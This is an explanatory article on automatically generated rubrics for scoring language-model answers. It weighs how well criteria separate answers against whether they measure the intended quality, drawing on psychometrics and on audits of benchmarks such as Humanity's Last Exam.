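# Automatically generated evaluation rubrics and the trade-off between discrimination and validity

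## How rubrics score answers, and what discrimination and validity mean

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that a person or program uses to score an answer. Teachers have long marked essays and projects this way, and AI developers now use rubrics to score the output of language models. A second model, called the verifier, usually reads each answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. Increasingly, a model also writes the criteria.

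A model can write dozens of criteria, so developers need a rule for choosing among them. One natural rule is to keep the criteria that best separate strong answers from weak ones. Educational testers have chosen exam questions this way since at least the 1930s, and they call this power to separate *discrimination*. They also know that a question can separate people well and still measure something it wasn't meant to test. That is a problem of *validity*, which concerns whether scores mean what people take them to mean.

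### Why developers use rubrics, and who writes them

A task with one right answer doesn't need a rubric, because a program can be run against its tests and a sum can be checked against an answer key. A letter of complaint or a piece of medical advice has no answer key. For tasks like these, developers have often relied on human preferences. People pick the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their picks. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) objects that such models tend to pick up on length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases, and that they need a great many comparisons. A rubric replaces one large judgement with several small ones that anybody can inspect. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists four properties that make a set of criteria a rubric: the criteria are written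 in plain language, they are related by an explicit structure, each is independent of the others, and a second evaluator could repeat the check.

Experts write some rubrics. For ResearcherBench, which Rao and Callison-Burch use in *Autorubric* (2026), experienced AI researchers wrote 931 weighted criteria for only 65 questions. Gunjal and colleagues wanted rubrics for some 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, far too many for experts, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini write them. They gave the model the question, a reference answer and four category labels for its criteria: essential, important, optional and pitfall (a common mistake). Other developers give the model only the user's request, as in the template of *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), or show it several answers of differing quality and ask it what sets them apart.

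Gunjal and colleagues list four properties that a generated rubric should have. It should be based on expert guidance, ideally from a human expert and otherwise from a good substitute such as a reference answer. It should cover several dimensions of quality, including common errors. It should weight criteria by importance, so that factual correctness counts for more than style. Each criterion should be self-contained, so that a verifier can judge it without outside knowledge. The list does not include separating good answers from bad. All four properties concern the rubric and the task, so a developer can check them before any model has written an answer.

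To test such rubrics, the team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rubric scores as its reward, and graded it on 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. Training on the physicians' own rubrics gave a score of 34.8%. Model-written rubrics gave 35.9% when the model writing them had seen a reference answer and 32.0% when it had not. Using a plain rating from 1 to 10 as the reward, with no rubric, gave 23.9%, or 31.7% when the rater could see the reference answer. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the reference answer, and a rubric written without one did little better than a plain rating that used one.

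### From criteria to a score

The usual score is the share of the available weight that an answer earns:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the verifier marks that criterion as met and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps scores comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

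One of the medical prompts in *Rubrics as Rewards* concerns how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe metabolic acidosis in the first four hours. The generated rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall. In training, each criterion in these categories carried a weight of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. Pitfalls were phrased positively ("avoids misinformation"), so they count toward the total weight of 5.3. An answer that misses one essential criterion and meets everything else scores 4.3/5.3, or about 0.81. One essential criterion requires a dose of "about 150 mEq", a figure that the rubric writer took from the reference answer. A physician who recommended a different but equally cautious dose would lose about a fifth of the score.

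Rao and Callison-Burch vary the formula by allowing negative weights for criteria that describe faults. Each fault an answer commits lowers its score. They divide the total by the sum of the positive weights alone and limit the result to between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the verifier the whole rubric and asking for a single rating, which did somewhat better in their tests than the weighted sum. But a single rating doesn't show which criteria produced the score, and that information is needed to measure how well each criterion separates answers.

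Every c in the formula is a model's verdict, which can be wrong. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash mark students' chemistry answers, it agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of 819 decisions, and on 80.7% after seeing five marked examples. They also compared two verifiers on ResearcherBench, which gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Both verifiers ranked the three research systems in the same order, but the gap between the top two systems was statistically significant with only one verifier. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends that developers report how often a verifier wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects on each checklist item, which requires correct labels from another source.

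Rubric scores have two main uses, and both depend on differences between scores. A benchmark averages the scores over many prompts and ranks models by the result. In training, each answer's score becomes a reward, and the model shifts towards the kind of answer that scored higher.

### The discrimination index

Testers measure discrimination with a subtraction. They rank the examinees by total score, take a high group and a low group of equal size, and compute for each question:

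D = pass rate of the upper group − pass rate of the lower group

Tristan Lopez (1998), in *The Item Discrimination Index*, gives the usual convention of comparing the top and bottom 27% of examinees, which goes back to Truman Kelley's 1939 work. D runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means that weak examinees do better on the question than strong ones, and testers discard such questions. Linacre (2002), in *Item Discrimination Indices*, cites R. L. Ebel's 1954 proposal to treat values of 0.4 and above as high and values below 0.2 as low. An extremely high D can be a drawback, because the question may only repeat what the other questions already reveal, a problem known as the attenuation paradox.

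Two properties of D matter for rubrics. First, its maximum depends on how easy the question is. Tristan Lopez shows that when more than 73% of examinees succeed, D can be at most the failure rate divided by 0.27. A question that 90% answer correctly can therefore reach only 0.37, which is below Ebel's mark, however well it is written. A question that everyone answers correctly has a D of exactly zero. Second, D varies with the sample. The same question has a lower D among people of similar ability than in a mixed group, so Tristan Lopez regards D values as describing the sample rather than the question.

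The index can be applied to rubrics by replacing questions with criteria and examinees with answers. The verifier's errors then affect the observed D. If it gives the wrong verdict at the same rate e in both groups, the observed D is the true D multiplied by (1 − 2e), so with 20% errors, a true D of 0.5 appears as 0.3. Errors that differ between the groups are worse. If the verifier is more lenient towards polished prose, for example, and the upper group's answers are more polished, a criterion that both groups meet equally often will appear to discriminate.

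Evidence from school-type tests suggests that a model may struggle to judge from a criterion's wording alone how well it will discriminate. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) reports that models asked directly for the discrimination of reading-comprehension questions did not reliably predict the values measured on human learners. An estimate from the answers of a varied pool of models did better, but its rank correlation with the human values, within a proficiency level, was only 0.231. Criteria for AI answers may be easier to judge than questions for language learners, but a developer who wants discriminating criteria is probably safer testing them on real answers.

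Training supplies a strong reason to want them. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to one prompt and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average. The advantage of answer i, which sets how far training pushes the model towards or away from it, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

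where rᵢ is the rubric score and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If all the answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured how often this happens. They trained a Qwen3-8B model to answer prompts and to write rubrics, in alternating phases of fixed length, and checked it on 100 fixed prompts. Up to step 800, between 27% and 32% of the answer groups had identical scores; by step 1,000 the share was 44%. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which standardizes each criterion separately, describes the same effect one level down: a criterion on which all scored answers agree contributes no gradient.

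Identical scores can mean that the rubric is too coarse to separate the answers, or that the answers are equally good. Chen, Jiang and colleagues try to distinguish these cases by measuring how much the answers differ in wording and meaning. If they differ little, training skips the group. If they differ a lot, the rubric is treated as the problem, and the rubric writer gets further training on that prompt. The rule is sensible but can be wrong, since two letters with almost no sentences in common can serve their purpose equally well.

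### Validity and its two threats

The standard account of validity comes from the psychologist Samuel Messick. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) defines it as an overall judgement of how far evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. Validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test. For example, a mathematics test may support the conclusion that a pupil can do algebra but not that her school is good. The quality or ability that the scores should reflect is called the *construct*. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the same idea to AI benchmarks, where the construct may be something as loose as "reasoning".

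Messick names two major threats to validity. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test is too narrow and leaves out something important. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, the test is too broad, and something other than the construct affects the scores. The irrelevant factor can make a task harder, as when a science test is written in such difficult prose that poor readers fail on material they know, or easier, as when some pupils have already read the passage in a comprehension test. A test can have both problems.

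Deciding what is irrelevant to a construct requires first defining the construct and then arguing the case. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas may count as contamination in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Messick also holds that a theory of the construct should guide both the choice of tasks and the scoring rubric.

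Both threats apply almost unchanged to generated rubrics. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that a rubric which misses an important requirement or includes an irrelevant dimension can yield a misleading reward, however fluent the accompanying feedback. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) quantifies the threats. Five simulated experts derive objectives from the user's instruction and rate every criterion against every objective on a scale from 0 to 3. A criterion that rates low against all of them is probably irrelevant. The experts also rate decoys, such as criteria from a neighbouring subject and generic statements about quality, which the real criteria have to outscore. The procedure requires no answers to the prompt, but it does require simulated experts who understand what the user wanted, an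 understanding the rubric writer may have lacked.

### An email to a landlord

An invented example shows how discrimination and validity can differ. A tenant asks for a short email telling the landlord that the boiler failed on a given date. A strong model writes answers S1 and S2, a weak model writes W1 and W2, and a rubric generator proposes three criteria.

| Criterion | S1 | S2 | W1 | W2 | D |
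|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that the boiler failed | met | met | met | met | 0 |
| Gives the date of the failure | met | met | met | not met | 0.5 |
| Cites a housing statute | met | met | not met | not met | 1 |

For the D values, the strong model's answers are the upper group and the weak model's are the lower group. Scoring the answers on the two things the tenant asked for, with equal weights, gives S1, S2 and W1 full marks and W2 half. If a developer keeps only the most discriminating criterion, S1 and S2 score 1, but W1 scores 0 despite doing everything the tenant asked. W2 also scores 0, so the rubric no longer distinguishes an email with the date from one without it.

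The rubric has both of the problems Messick warns about. It no longer includes the failure and the date, which is construct underrepresentation, and its statute criterion affects every score although the tenant never mentioned the law, which is construct-irrelevant variance. Researchers also class the statute criterion as a separate defect, over-constraint, because it requires a detail that a good answer can omit.

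If the construct is a letter that gets a boiler repaired, a reference to the law may make the letter stronger. The criterion could then reasonably stay in the rubric with a small weight, marked optional. Its D of 1 does not settle whether the reference strengthens the letter. The boiler, by contrast, belongs in any plausible construct for this request.

### True quality and its stand-ins

Discrimination is evidence for validity when the answers are sorted by true quality. Suppose a reader who knows what the tenant wanted rates S1, S2 and W1 as good emails and W2 as a poor one. The date criterion now has a D of 1, because every good email meets it and the poor one doesn't. The statute criterion drops to 0.67, so the most discriminating criterion is now one that the tenant cared about. Messick recommends similar evidence, such as comparisons of how novices and experts solve problems. But 0.67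 is still high for an irrelevant criterion. It is high because the emails that cite a statute also happen to give the date. A criterion that only correlates with quality will discriminate well even when the answers are sorted correctly.

In practice nobody has such a reader for every prompt, and a developer who did could use the reader's verdicts as the reward, without a rubric. Developers commonly sort the answers in one of three other ways. The first is by the strength of the model that wrote them. The strong–weak edge is a criterion's pass rate on a stronger model's answers minus its pass rate on a weaker model's. This works to the extent that stronger models write better answers to the prompt in question, but it also rewards their mannerisms. The second is by preference label, which brings back the annotators' biases that rubrics were supposed to avoid. The third, used in classical testing,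 is by total score. A question then discriminates if it agrees with the other questions, so in a test made up mostly of irrelevant questions, more irrelevant questions would count as discriminating.

The rubric training of Chen, Jiang and colleagues has a similar circularity. The rubric writer earns its reward by widening the score gap between two answers to a prompt on which the old rubric failed to separate the group. The old rubric's scores also determine which answer should rank higher, with a fixed rule for breaking exact ties. When those scores are tied, a new rubric can earn the full reward by separating the answers in an arbitrary direction. *MatrixReward* (2026) uses a more cautious prompt, which gives the rubric writer four ranked answers with instructions to treat the ranking "as guidance, not ground truth", to ground each criterion in the request, and to avoid unsupported requirements.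 A writer that followed those instructions would leave the statute out, though a model may not follow them.

All four emails meet the criterion about the boiler's failure, so its D is zero however they are grouped, even by true quality. School tests have the same problem. ASCD's *Why Standardized Tests Don't Measure Educational Quality* (1999), an article from an American educators' association, explains that test makers want questions that about half the pupils get right, because these spread the scores most, and that they usually drop questions that 80% or more get right. But pupils often do well on a topic because teachers think it important and stress it, so the better important material is taught, the less likely it is to be on the test.

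The loss is easy to miss in training because removing a criterion that every answer in a group meets barely changes the advantages. Such a criterion adds the same amount to every score, and subtracting the mean removes that amount. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change in total weight, so only the tiny effect of ε remains. But training changes the model, and once the criterion is gone, later answers can fail to meet it and lose no reward. Under the statute-only rubric, for example, an email that cites the law but never mentions the boiler gets full marks.

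*CalibratedRubric* (2026) chooses criteria by balancing validity, discriminative information and parsimony, since every extra criterion requires more calls to the verifier. It sets a threshold for validity, so a criterion cannot be included for its discrimination alone. Neither validity nor discrimination can be observed directly, so the method estimates both from the verdicts of several verifiers and a small set of human labels. The human labels are important despite their small number, because agreement among verifiers shows only that they can apply a criterion consistently. That consistency is necessary, but verifiers could easily agree on which emails cite a statute, for example, even if an expert would not endorse that criterion.

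## A German language test whose most discriminating item was unfair

For the Dutch National Institute for Educational Measurement, John de Jong wrote tests of how well students understood spoken German, French and English. Each question used a piece of native speech, such as an excerpt from German radio. De Jong gave every test to Dutch students and to native speakers of the same age, whose answers showed how people with full command of the language would do. *Undesirable Item Discrimination* (Masters, 1993) uses a note de Jong wrote in August 1987 to describe two questions he deleted.

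One question discriminated much less than the rest of its test. De Jong found that the speaker in the recording contradicted himself, so even native speakers struggled to tell what he meant. The other question, from a different test, was unusually discriminating, with German students doing unusually well on it compared with Dutch students. Its recording was a conversation about German politics, so German students could draw on what they already knew, which gave them an advantage unrelated to command of German.

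Native speakers and learners differ in more than language, so a question that separates the two groups may reflect one of those other differences. That is the reason for deleting the politics question, even though, as Masters admits, a question that is clear to native speakers and hard for learners might seem ideal for a language test. A strong model's answers likewise differ from a weak model's in more than quality.

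Masters gives no figures for either question, and the explanation comes from reading the politics item rather than from an experiment. A direct check would compare Dutch students who follow German politics with equally fluent students who don't.

### When more discrimination is worse

Masters generalised from such cases in *Item discrimination: When more is worse* (1988), arguing that very high discrimination can be a symptom of a fault in an item. The item may also be sensitive to a second trait that goes along with ability, which gives able people an extra advantage. He suggests three such advantages: opportunity to learn (some pupils' schools taught the topic), opportunity to answer (slow workers never reach the last questions) and test-wiseness (skill at taking tests). Test makers who treat the most discriminating items as the best will tend to collect items with this fault, and they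 make the distortion worse if they also give those items more weight.

An unfair item can look ordinary. ASCD's 1999 article on standardized tests gives a science question for 11-year-olds that explains that fruits contain seeds, then asks which of orange, pumpkin, apple and celery is not a fruit. A child whose family buys celery has an advantage over one who has never seen it. Items linked to family income spread scores effectively because income varies widely and correlates with school performance. An article in Edutopia, an American education magazine, asserts that test developers learned to exploit this link. Neither article gives response data showing how much of the spread on such questions comes from income.

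### How an unwanted trait raises discrimination

A common model of a test item, which Ferrando (2012) analyses in *Assessing the discriminating power of item and test scores*, treats the score as a constant, plus the trait multiplied by a loading, plus error. Leaving out the constant and adding an unwanted trait gives

X = aθ + bη + error

Here X is the score on the item, θ is the ability that the test should measure, and η is the unwanted trait, such as knowledge of German politics. All three are standardised, so each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between θ and η is ρ, and the error is unrelated to either. The covariance of X with θ is then

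cov(X, θ) = a · var(θ) + b · cov(η, θ) = a + bρ

Because X and θ both have a standard deviation of 1, a + bρ is also their correlation. It measures how well the item discriminates on true ability.

Suppose a = 0.3, b = 0.6 and ρ = 0.7. The item's correlation with θ is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.72. A pure item, which depends on θ alone with a loading of 0.6, has a correlation of 0.60. A tester who ranks the items by discrimination will prefer the politics item, although an extra standard deviation of political knowledge raises its score twice as much as an extra standard deviation of German. The item also correlates more strongly with politics (0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.81) than with German. With the same loadings, it would discriminate less than the pure item if ρ were below 0.5.

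The tester's choice would be defensible if the test had only one question, because the politics item predicts ability better in this population. It is still unfair to anyone whose political knowledge is better or worse than their German would suggest. Adding items to the test averages out the errors but not the effect of a trait that all the items share. The table shows how the average score on a test of identical items would correlate with θ.

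| Number of items | All pure | All drawing on politics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.86 |

With four or more items, the pure test is better, and no number of politics items can raise the correlation above 0.86. A tester who judged the items one at a time would miss this, because every politics item does better on its own than any pure item.

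Weighting each item by its correlation with θ has the effect that Masters describes. In a test with ten items of each kind, a standard deviation of political knowledge affects the unweighted average score two-thirds as much as a standard deviation of German. With weighting, political knowledge affects the score three-quarters as much. In practice, testers have to use the total score in place of θ, which favors the politics items further once there are many of them.

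These figures also assume that ρ stays at 0.7. A student who crams German politics before the exam gains marks without learning any German. Training a language model on rubric scores can have the same effect on a larger scale. If an irrelevant feature is easier to produce than a better answer, the correlation that made the criterion look good can disappear during training.

### The attenuation paradox

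Selecting for discrimination can damage a test even when every item measures only the intended skill. A test is *reliable* if it would rank people in much the same order each time, and reliability rises when the items correlate strongly with one another. In 1945 the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen advised test makers who wanted reliability to use highly correlated items of equal difficulty that about half the examinees would get right. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) recounts that Gulliksen also saw the absurd result of taking this advice too far. Scores vary most when half the examinees get everything right and the other half get nothing right, but such scores don't distinguish between people in the same half.

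Tucker (1946), in *Maximum Validity of a Test with Equivalent Items*, looked for the best compromise. He assumed that ability follows a normal distribution and that the chance of a correct answer rises with ability along the same S-shaped curve for every item. In his examples, scores on a 100-item test correlated most strongly with true ability when the correlation between items was below 0.3.

The effect can be calculated from Tucker's assumptions for a 100-item test in which half the examinees get each item right. If the items correlate 0.2 with one another, the test score correlates 0.97 with ability. If they correlate 0.6, the score's correlation with ability falls to 0.92. If they correlate perfectly, anyone who passes one item passes them all, so the score correlates 0.80 with ability, the same as a single item.

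Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954. She objected that test theory treated reliability as its most basic concept, even though increasing reliability beyond a certain point makes a test less valid. Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that the usual correlation coefficient was the wrong measure because it assumes a straight-line relation between scores and ability. He still found the paradox with a suitable coefficient, but over a smaller range, and he thought people greatly exaggerated how often it occurs in real tests. Engelhard notes in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* (1993) that Tucker himself thought it safer for items to be too reliable than not reliable enough.

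The calculation above supports Lord. Tripling the correlation between items from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers validity by only 0.05, and few real tests have items that similar. The paradox also depends on the items being equally difficult, because highly discriminating items of graded difficulty would separate people at many levels. Engelhard's *Resolving the attenuation paradox* (1994) therefore recommends using items that differ in difficulty but have similar discrimination, and deleting both the least and the most discriminating ones. He adds that testers should first find out why an item's discrimination is extreme.

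Repeated requirements may inflate discrimination more in rubrics than in exams. A rubric often has fewer than ten criteria, and a model can easily write the same requirement in several forms. If three criteria require a legal reference in different words, an answer will tend to meet all three or none. Each will appear to discriminate well, partly because its results match those of the other two.

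### Questions that everyone should get right

A different objection concerns the purpose of the test. In 1963 Robert Glaser introduced criterion-referenced testing, which asks whether a person has mastered some defined material rather than how that person ranks among others. W. James Popham recalls in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, a retrospective published by ASCD, that nothing more appeared on the subject until 1969, when he and T. R. Husek published an analysis of it. According to *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, the pair pointed out that much of traditional test theory worked badly for such tests.

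One difficulty appeared in the landlord example, where the criterion that every email met had a discrimination of zero. Likewise, if every candidate in a lifeguard exam can tow a swimmer to shore, the towing exercise doesn't discriminate, but dropping it would be reckless. The exercise doesn't help an examiner rank the candidates, but an examiner who has to certify that they can save a swimmer needs it more than any other. Rubrics serve both purposes, since a developer may want to know which of two answers is better and whether either is good enough to send.

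Woodson, in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, disagreed that such tests can do without variance. He thought this argument mistakenly judged items by the statistics of one sample. The lifeguard exercise also illustrates his point, because it would sharply separate trained candidates from people who had never taken the course. On his view, zero discrimination may only mean that the tester compared the wrong groups. The same remedy is available for rubrics, because a criterion that all of today's answers meet might separate them well from a much weaker model's answers. This helps only if somebody has such answers and thinks to use them, and it fails for some essential requirements that are so easy that even a very weak model meets them.

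Ignoring discrimination and relying on content doesn't guarantee validity either. *Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures* (Linn, 1980) criticises the assumption that a test must be valid if its makers have defined the material carefully and sampled questions from it. Complete definitions exist mostly for narrow skills such as arithmetic. Even with a complete definition, a low score shows only that the pupil answered few questions correctly. Concluding that the pupil can't do the work or needs remedial lessons requires further evidence. A rubric that covers every part of a request could likewise give misleading scores if the verifier misjudges the answers or the weights are wrong.

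### Why testers still measure discrimination

Low discrimination is often a sign of a bad question, as it was with de Jong's self-contradicting speaker. *Examination of the Quality of Multiple-choice Items on Classroom Tests* analysed 1,198 questions from sixteen undergraduate tests. The average discrimination coefficient was 0.25, and more than 30% of the questions fell below 0.20, the study's threshold for a satisfactory question. Of the 3,819 wrong answer options, 45% were flawed, meaning that either fewer than 5% of students chose them or the students who chose them tended to have higher test scores. An option that attracts the better students may well be a defensible answer, and a teacher reading through the test could easily overlook it. With coefficients this low, most teachers have more to gain from repairing questions that discriminate poorly than from worrying about ones that discriminate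 too strongly.

A more surprising defence is that questions that partly measure something irrelevant can still add up to a good test. Roznowski and Reith (1999), in *Examining the Measurement Quality of Tests Containing Differentially Functioning Items*, used the answers of 2,145 American high-school students to 125 questions in vocabulary, reading, mathematics, science, writing and civics. They flagged questions on which male and female students of the same overall level had clearly different odds of success, and did the same for Black and White students. The gender comparison left 85 questions unflagged, and the race comparison 78. They then built tests of equal length from flagged and unflagged questions.

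One 38-item test consisted only of questions that the gender comparison had flagged, some favouring men and some favouring women. Its scores correlated 0.81 with male students' results on the SAT, a college entrance exam, and 0.79 with female students'. For a test of 38 unflagged questions, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.79. Female students' scores on the two tests correlated 0.85 with each other. Given the reliabilities that Roznowski and Reith report, even two tests of exactly the same ability would not be expected to correlate much higher.

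Roznowski and Reith explain this by the way total scores accumulate. A test with N items has N(N − 1) covariances between items but only N item variances, so the total mostly reflects what the items have in common. They set two conditions for keeping items with an irrelevant component: every item must also measure the intended trait, and the irrelevant influences must differ from item to item. The earlier model shows the effect of the second condition. If each of twenty items has the same loadings as the politics item but draws on a different second trait, and these traits are related only through θ, the average score correlates 0.98 with θ. That is higher than both the 0.85 when all the items draw on politics and the 0.96 when all are pure.

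The study is weaker evidence on fairness. If every member of one group gets the same bonus on a question, the correlations within each group don't change, so most of the figures above would not show it. Roznowski and Reith also compared the equations that predict exam results from test scores. Some intercepts for the tests made up entirely of flagged questions differed significantly from those for the unflagged tests, but in no consistent direction. They advise against keeping questions that clearly favour one group unless others offset them. They also cite a simulation by Fritz Drasgow in which questions all biased in the same direction changed test scores by at most 0.4 standard deviations, which is still enough to move an average candidate to about the 66th percentile.

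By these standards, one question about politics in a varied German test would probably have had little effect on how the Dutch students ranked. De Jong still had good reason to delete it, because it put the whole Dutch group at a disadvantage against native speakers, and a German test can't offset that with a question about Dutch politics. Generated rubrics may often fail the second of Roznowski and Reith's conditions. If one model writes all the criteria after reading the same strong answers, several criteria could reflect the same habit of the strong model, and their irrelevant parts would add up instead of cancelling out.

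### Checking a suspiciously good item

*Is it quality, is it redundancy, or is model inadequacy?* (Ferrando and Morales-Vives, 2023, *Anales de Psicología*) offers practical checks for very high discrimination estimates. For personality and attitude questionnaires, it gives 0.3 to 0.7 as the normal range for loadings and recommends always inspecting an item with a loading above 0.9. Such values can come from a small sample, overlapping items, or giving a clinical questionnaire to mostly healthy people. Overlap is hard to spot because the fitting procedure can absorb it by raising the loadings of the overlapping items, so the model still appears to fit well.

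Researchers tested a five-item scale of life satisfaction on 1,545 adults. The item "I am satisfied with my life" had a loading of 0.95 and correlated best with a separate measure of resilience. By the usual rules, it was the best of the five. But the scale's correlation with resilience was 0.44 with the item and 0.43 without it. The item practically restated the construct, so it added almost nothing to the other four, and the researchers recommend removing it. The main benefit would be a shorter scale, since keeping the item did no visible harm to validity. In a rubric, an overlapping criterion requires an extra call to the verifier and gives one quality double weight. The equivalent check would be to delete the criterion and see whether the scores agree any less with expert judgements.

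Ferrando and Morales-Vives's other example supports discrimination as a sign of validity. They gave 743 secondary-school students the 21-item Beck Depression Inventory and a separate questionnaire measuring emotional stability. Most students had few symptoms, which probably inflated the estimates, and the most discriminating items separated only the minority with strong symptoms. Even so, the more discriminating items were also more closely related to emotional stability. Across the 21 items, the correlation between discrimination and this outside evidence of validity was 0.9. Since the students filled in both questionnaires themselves, a shared answering style could account for part of that agreement, and the researchers say that the outside measure should ideally be something other than a test.

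## Humanity's Last Exam and Arena-Hard: choosing questions that models fail or that separate them

School testers usually drop questions that nearly every pupil gets right, and the makers of AI benchmarks have a stronger reason to do so, because a benchmark exists largely to compare models. If every leading model answers almost all the questions correctly, the benchmark can't separate them. Suppose two models would, in the long run, answer 97% and 98% of a certain kind of question correctly. On a test of 500 such questions, the one-point gap is about as large as its standard error, so chance could easily reverse the ranking. If the models instead averaged 70% and 80% on 500 harder questions, the gap would be nearly four times its standard error.

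By 2025 leading models had reached or passed human level on MMLU and GPQA, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard page for *Humanity's Last Exam*. Both question sets had recently been hard, and *Humanity's Last Exam* is meant to succeed them. Hard questions are also expensive. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, put the cost of GPQA's 500 multiple-choice questions at more than $120,000.

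Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that the models of the day failed. Arena-Hard, which Li and colleagues built, kept the kind of user request on which strong and weak models tend to differ. Both projects selected questions before deciding how to score answers, but they faced the same problems as developers who select rubric criteria.

### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected questions for Humanity's Last Exam from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Several leading models attempted every submission first. A question with an exact answer went to human reviewers only if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than guessing.

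About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the questions and suggested improvements, and reviewers and organisers chose the final set in a second round. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. After publication, the organisers paid readers to report errors and removed questions that a web search could easily answer. They finalised the exam at 2,500 public questions in April 2025. The first models to take it scored below 10%.

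### Why failed questions are often faulty

A model can fail a question because it is hard or because the answer key is wrong, and the filter treats both cases alike. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of submissions have a wrong key. Models are marked wrong on 95% of those, since a correct answer doesn't match the key, and on 10% of the sound questions. A third of the questions that pass the filter would then have wrong keys.

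| Submissions | Share of all submissions | Share that models fail | Kept, as a share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | 5% | 95% | 4.75% |
| Sound | 95% | 10% | 9.50% |
| Total | 100% | | 14.25% |

One third of the kept questions are faulty (0.0475 / 0.1425), although only one submission in twenty was. In general, if a share p of submissions is faulty, and models fail a share f of the faulty ones and s of the sound ones, then

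faulty share of kept questions = pf / (pf + (1 − p)s)

Better models make the problem worse, because they lower s and leave f almost unchanged. If models failed only 2% of sound questions, 71% of the kept questions would be faulty. Human review helps, but it has to be thorough. With the original numbers, 20% of the remaining questions would still be faulty if reviewers caught half of the wrong keys and rejected nothing else.

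The real exam sent about 19% of submissions to its reviewers. At that rate, if only 3% of submissions had wrong answer keys, models failed 95% of those, and reviewers caught none, about 15% of the final questions would have been faulty. This could happen without cheating, because contributors who made an honest mistake were more likely to submit a question that the models failed, and so to stay in the running for a prize.

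### What the audits found

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. An AI agent checked 321 text-only questions against the scientific literature, with help from independent specialists (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed work supported about half of the official answers and directly contradicted about 30%, while the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the share of incorrect or misleading answers at 29%. FutureHouse also released a vetted subset of 149 questions.

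Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, replied with lower estimates. They report that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of questions across the exam and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. With only one reviewer per question, the rate was 25%. Some of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore reflect the number of reviewers, since a lone reviewer can also be wrong. The two audits also measured different things, because a published paper can contradict an answer that most specialists would accept. Even the lowest figure implies that a model with perfect knowledge would score only about 85%.

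Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba (2026) reviewed all 2,500 Humanity's Last Exam questions for *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Not all the revised questions had wrong answer keys, because some needed repairs only to the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score.

One faulty question concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original key put the rate below 1, on the grounds that different hardware routines give slightly different numbers. In theory the rate is exactly 1, which is the answer in the corrected key. A model that answered 1 would have been marked wrong under the original key, and that failure would have counted toward including the question in the exam.

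Correcting the questions raised scores a great deal. GPT-5.2 went from 14.4% to 52.5% on the questions whose text or answer key had changed, and from 33.4% to 43.3% across all text-only questions. The six other models in the results table gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points across all text-only questions. The faults had badly distorted the estimate of how much the models knew, but correcting them left the ranking unchanged and barely narrowed the gap between the best and the worst, from 20.5 points to 19.2. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to flag suspicious questions and to suggest some repairs, so the new keys may still lean towards answers that models tend to give, even though experts made the final decisions.

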